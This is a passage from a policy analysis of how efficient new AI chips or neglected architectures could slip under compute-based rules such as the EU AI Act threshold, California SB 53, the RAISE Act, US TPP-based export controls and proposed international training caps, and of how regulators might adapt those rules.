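How much a warning sign should change the forecast depends on how often the sign would appear anyway. A sign that is five times as likely before a jump as otherwise should raise the 18% chance in the earlier example to 53%. Large chip orders would probably be at least that strong a sign, because they are expensive and would come a year or more before the chips were in wide use. Byrnes's scenario would give less warning, since he expects the new paradigm to look like a minor research topic until two years or less before superintelligence.

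Announcements of simulated chips are weak evidence that a shift is coming, because start-ups will publish them either way. Frostbite's efficiency figures are also simulated, so they deserve little weight until someone manufactures the chip.

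## Policy analysis: what a shift would do to compute thresholds, export controls and training caps

Several governments use computing power to decide which AI models and chips to regulate. If a new architecture needed far fewer operations to train, laws based on training compute could stop covering some powerful models. Export controls are based mainly on a chip's arithmetic performance, so they could miss a chip whose strength is its memory. Regulators can usually change a rule faster than manufacturers can produce a new kind of chip, but they have to notice the shift first.

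### The rules that count compute

The EU's AI Act places extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reflects amendments up to 27 July 2026, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Service Desk's *Recital 111* adds that this total includes the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

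California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. SB 53's strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

US export controls measure chips instead of models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sets the limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as

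TPP = 2 × M × bit length

where M is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres gives its performance density.

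| Rule | Trigger | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US chip controls, upper tier | TPP of 4,800, or TPP of 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | Limits from the January 2025 text; BIS still uses TPP |
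| US data-centre control | More than 12 million TPP in total | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The last rule covers renting chips instead of buying them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments.

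The same rule removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. That control had its own threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, but the government never enforced it.

### Fewer operations for the same capability

If a new architecture gave a 30-fold compute-equivalent gain, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold in all three laws. The next table shows the effect of other gains. Its last column shows how long ordinary progress would take to achieve the same reduction if efficiency improves threefold a year.

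| Gain | Operations needed | EU trigger (10²⁵) | State triggers (10²⁶) | Ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below | 0.4 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below | 1.0 year |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ | At the limit | Below | 2.1 years |
| 30-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below | 3.1 years |

Most careful tests of neglected designs have found gains of threefold or less, so the 30-fold case is speculative. Better algorithms are already weakening the link between compute thresholds and capability, and a shift in hardware would weaken it at once by as much as several years of better algorithms.

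The new chip would lower the operation count only if it led developers to switch to an architecture that needs fewer operations. If operations just became ten times cheaper, a developer with a fixed budget would use ten times as many, and more developers would cross the thresholds.

Training thresholds also miss most efficiency gains in inference, such as those from skipping zeros. A developer could use cheaper inference to let a model reason longer about each question, and none of that extra compute would count towards the threshold. The EU's threshold is a partial exception because it includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which is a form of inference.

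### What counts as an operation

The EU's compute threshold refers to floating-point operations, while California's also includes integer operations. Intel's Loihi 2 chip uses integers, so training on a chip like it would count toward California's threshold. Read literally, the EU law might not count it, though a regulator or court could read the law more broadly.

Skipped zeros also make the training total uncertain. By the earlier estimate, the total for a 75% sparse model almost doubles if the chip processes every zero.

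Under the US chip rule, BIS explicitly uses the dense rate for chips that handle both sparse and dense matrices, so a chip gets no extra TPP for skipping zeros. A chip with a TPP of 1,500 would be below the upper limits. But if it skipped zeros perfectly, it could run a network with 87.5% zeros as fast as a chip with a TPP of about 3,900 could run an equally good dense network. TPP would therefore understate what the chip can do, though the gap is fairly small.

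The chip rule covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units". Its list of examples includes in-memory processors but not optical or noise-based chips. Their omission is probably not a serious obstacle to controlling them, because *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that ordinary CPUs would need a licence if they exceeded the limits, even though BIS did not list them. The word "digital" matters more, because the rule is unclear about how to treat a chip with no digital circuits, though most analogue and optical designs include some.

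| Kind of chip | Does the TPP formula fit? |
|---|---|
| Event-driven digital chip | Yes, but it ignores the benefit of skipping zeros |
| Optical matrix multiplier | Mostly, because the chip multiplies and adds |
| Analogue in-memory chip | Partly, because a conductance has no obvious bit length |
| Noise-based or oscillator chip | Poorly, because its basic step is a physical process |

The TPP of Extropic's proposed chip depends heavily on how officials interpret its design. Each of its million nodes would combine signals from about 12 neighbours, roughly 5 million times a second. Counting each signal as one multiply-accumulate step gives 60 trillion steps per second. The nodes have one-bit values, which implies a TPP of 120, but an official who treated the connection strengths as 8-bit numbers would get 960. Both figures are under the limits, but for a chip twice the size they would be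 240 and 1,920, and the higher one could require a licence.

Officials could instead count the operations a digital computer would need to simulate the chip. This would give absurd results, since even a single NOT gate can take millions of operations to simulate.

The problem is not yet urgent for the training laws, because all the noise-based and oscillator models described earlier were trained in simulation on conventional computers, where training operations are easy to count. Counting would become difficult if developers learned to train large models on the physical devices.

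### Chips that would escape export controls

TPP measures peak arithmetic, which is a good guide to training speed but a poor guide to text generation speed. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model serving one user, a GPU with a TPP of 18,000 produced at most 114 tokens per second because its memory was too slow. Two processors with DRAM stacked on top could together hold the same model and read 60 terabytes per second, enough for about 860 tokens per second. Each would need a TPP of about 480, far below the limits.

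Such chips would be bad at training and at serving many users at once, both of which need much more arithmetic. But they could run a trained model for a single user more than seven times as fast as the controlled GPU.

BIS also controls high-bandwidth memory that exceeds 2 GB per second for each square millimetre of the package or stack. The control excludes packages that combine memory with a processor and mainly do processing, which probably describes the stacked design. It is unclear whether the control covers high-bandwidth flash, because BIS's definition mentions only DRAM as an example. If it does, a stack that reads 1,638 GB per second would exceed the limit unless it covered more than 819 square millimetres.

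In January 2026, BIS (2026) added a measure of memory speed to its licensing policy for China. Officials would review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for certain commercially available chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. Reading weights from on-chip SRAM does not use DRAM bandwidth. The SRAM design in Davies and colleagues' comparison reads 117,000 GB per second, none of which would count toward the DRAM limit.

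Controls based on the manufacturing process are harder to avoid. Under the 2025 rule, manufacturers must presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a controlled data-centre chip. They can overcome this presumption by, for example, providing a statement from an approved designer or showing that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit is 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed these options for some designers.

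This presumption would still cover the simulated 12 nm design that rivalled newer GPUs, but not Peking University's 40 nm memristor chip, which needs neither an advanced process nor high-bandwidth memory. Nobody has shown that a chip like that can run a large language model. If one could, China could make it in older factories, and controls on advanced manufacturing would become much less effective. A chip that relies on SRAM would probably still need a leading factory, because even the modelled version holds only half a gigabyte and an older process would fit less.

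More efficient architectures would weaken the data-centre rule even if the chips stayed the same. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s without triggering the rule. At 40% utilisation, those chips perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. With a 30-fold gain in efficiency, they could train a model that would otherwise take about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

### Large developers would gain too

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, while the performance effect lets each developer reach a higher level for the same money. They adapted the distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), in which Tucker and colleagues applied it to the amount of data a model needs.

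The access effect can be large. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. But the leading developers benefited from the same advances and moved on to better models.

The table applies both effects to a sudden 30-fold gain, assuming every developer gets the new chips and trains with as many operations as before.

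| Developer | Operations used | Equivalent with the old architecture | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 3 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁷ | All three laws |
| Mid-sized company | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | None |
| Small group | 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁴ | None |

The leader would still fall under all three laws, because it would use the gain to train a better model instead of a cheaper one. If the most dangerous capabilities appear first in the most advanced models, the thresholds would still cover the developer most likely to discover them. The mid-sized company would not be covered, even though its model would be as capable as one that used to exceed every trigger.

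Pilz and colleagues see the delay between these two events as a chance to prepare. Leading developers can test for dangerous capabilities, warn governments and use their stronger models to build defences before others catch up. In the example, the leader uses 60 times as much compute as the mid-sized company. With threefold yearly progress and constant budgets, the company would need 3.7 years to match the leader's present model. A 30-fold gain would leave a factor of two, which would take less than eight months to close.

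Some capabilities may not allow an effective defence. Pilz and colleagues mention biotechnology, where even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Specialised models can also need little compute. AlphaFold, a protein-structure program, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, so compute thresholds would miss a dangerous biological model trained with that many operations, with or without new hardware.

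The advantage of large developers could also shrink if performance reached a ceiling, because smaller developers would catch up while the leaders had little room to improve. But access to the new chips might be unequal. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips, and Pilz and colleagues expect each company's own teams to get them earlier and more cheaply than outside customers. A company that kept a new chip to itself would get the performance effect without giving others the access effect. Its compute budget would probably still exceed the legal thresholds, so regulators would know about the company but could underestimate how capable its models are.

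### Updating the rules

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary, and lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as possible reasons. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object to the amendment.

The Commission can also act without changing the compute threshold. The law covers models with sufficiently advanced capabilities whatever their training compute, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists criteria the Commission must consider when it designates a model on its own initiative. They include the model's size, its training data and its compute, which the Commission can estimate from other variables such as cost, time or energy. Such estimates would help with chips that don't perform countable operations. But an efficient chip would reduce all three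 variables, so the Commission would also have to adjust for the chip's efficiency. The Commission can also update the criteria, according to Mishcon de Reya.

The US has already revised its chip export controls once. BIS issued the first limits in October 2022, then learned that chips just outside them were nearly as good for training AI. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) replaced those limits about a year later. A new digital chip would take roughly five years to reach volume production, so a similar revision could be ready in time. Regulators would have much less warning of a software advance that let existing GPUs run a neglected architecture well.

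To keep covering the same capabilities after a 30-fold efficiency gain, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁵ operations to about 3.3 × 10²³. The lower threshold would also cover transformers trained with 3.3 × 10²³ operations, which would be far less capable. Regulators could avoid this by setting a separate conversion factor for each architecture, but they would need reliable tests that compare architectures at equal compute, and developers would have an incentive to dispute the results.

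Export officials could also regulate chips by manufacturing process and transistor count, since both measures work even for chips that don't fit the TPP formula. BIS said in 2025 that a factory often can't verify a chip's performance from its design file, but can verify the manufacturing process immediately and check the transistor count with the company that packages the chip. But these measures are crude and would cover many chips that have nothing to do with AI.

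### Triggers other than compute

Hooker, who named the hardware lottery, criticised thresholds more generally in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number is likely to become a poor guide. Her suggestions included thresholds that change over time and an index that combines compute with other indicators of risk. Her objection applies even without new hardware because better data and extra computation at inference also let smaller models catch up with larger ones.

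A compute threshold that changed over time could track the leading developers, but a mid-sized company with a newly efficient model would still be below it.

Testing capabilities directly would avoid the problem of efficiency, because a model that can help someone attack a computer network is dangerous regardless of the chip that trained it. But regulators can test a model only once it exists, and they need a way to choose which of many thousands to test. Tests can also miss capabilities that users discover later. Compute is a useful first filter because developers can estimate it before training begins. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls it "one of the relevant approximations" for capability.

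Thresholds based on training cost have the same weakness as compute thresholds. If a new chip and architecture cut the cost of training a model from $100 million on GPUs to $10 million, the developer would fall below any threshold between those figures. A company's total spending is more stable. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies, with total research and development spending as one possible trigger. This trigger would still cover a large company that put its savings into further research, but not a small group that used the new chips to train a powerful model.

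California's revenue test does not solve this problem, because it applies only to developers that have also trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A company with billions in revenue would be exempt if all its models stayed below that threshold. A revenue test that did not depend on compute would cover such a company.

### Proposals to cap training

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, want governments to prohibit large training runs and have drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Forethought reports that the draft limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations and assumes that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

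At that rate, developers could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP models in 4.2 years without exceeding the cap. The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms. It calls such limits "controversial and normally a bad idea" but necessary to prevent superintelligence.

Forethought thinks a cap might work better than this calculation implies, because part of the measured progress depended on training runs getting larger, which a cap would stop. If efficiency at fixed compute doubles every 13 months, as estimated earlier for runs of 10¹⁸ operations, matching a 10²⁶ model within the cap would take 7.2 years instead of 4.2. Forethought concludes that restrictions on research would then be less necessary.

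By the same reasoning, the opposite policy of slowing algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow looks weaker. A proposal called AI 2040 takes this approach and would let runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² operations by 2035. Forethought doubts that this would work, because larger runs make it easier to notice improvements that help more at larger scales. For example, if the transformer were only now being invented, even a badly built version would look far better than an LSTM at today's scale.

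### Would a cap hold against new hardware?

Forethought's argument applies only to gains that appear above the cap, and a run of 10²⁴ operations is already large. Forethought cites studies that estimate a sevenfold gain from mixture of experts at 10²² operations and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Both gains grow with compute, but a cap of 10²⁴ would not have prevented either. The hypothetical design with an exponent of 0.055 from the section on controlled experiments has a gain of 4.3 at 10²⁴ operations and 6.6 at 10²⁶, so the cap would prevent only part of its gain.

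Sparse networks and recurrent hybrids, the neglected designs most likely to benefit from new chips, fit the argument even less well. They seem to offer roughly constant gains, which developers could use in full under any cap, but the measured gains are small. A threefold gain would shorten the cap's useful life by about a year, by the MIRI draft's estimate.

A strict cap could also push large developers towards neglected architectures before any suitable chip exists. When the law limits operations, a rich developer can still afford an architecture that runs slowly on existing chips. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁴-operation transformer run in about three days. An architecture with a hardware penalty of 20 would take 58 days to perform the same number of operations, which is slow but practical.

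New chips would make more difference to enforcement. A secret project would need about 1,600 H100s to complete a 10²⁴-operation run of the penalised design within a year. If a new chip ran the design as efficiently as an H100 runs a transformer, about 80 of them would be enough, and inspectors would have to find a much smaller facility. Inspectors would also need to know that the new chips existed and how to rate them, which again requires defining an operation.

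The hardware penalty also weakens Forethought's point about discovery. In the forecasting example, a penalty of 20 hides a gain of more than sixfold, so researchers could easily overlook such a design until a chip that suited it arrived. That chip would also make small experiments cheaper, and a cap on the size of each run does not limit the number of small runs.

Limits on algorithm research would do little to prevent a hardware-driven gain, because many neglected architectures are already published. A government that wanted to prevent one would also have to restrict the development of new AI chips. That might be easier to enforce than a ban on algorithm research, since a chip project needs a factory, while an algorithm can be tested on a few rented GPUs. But chip restrictions would also block chips whose main benefit was to use less electricity.
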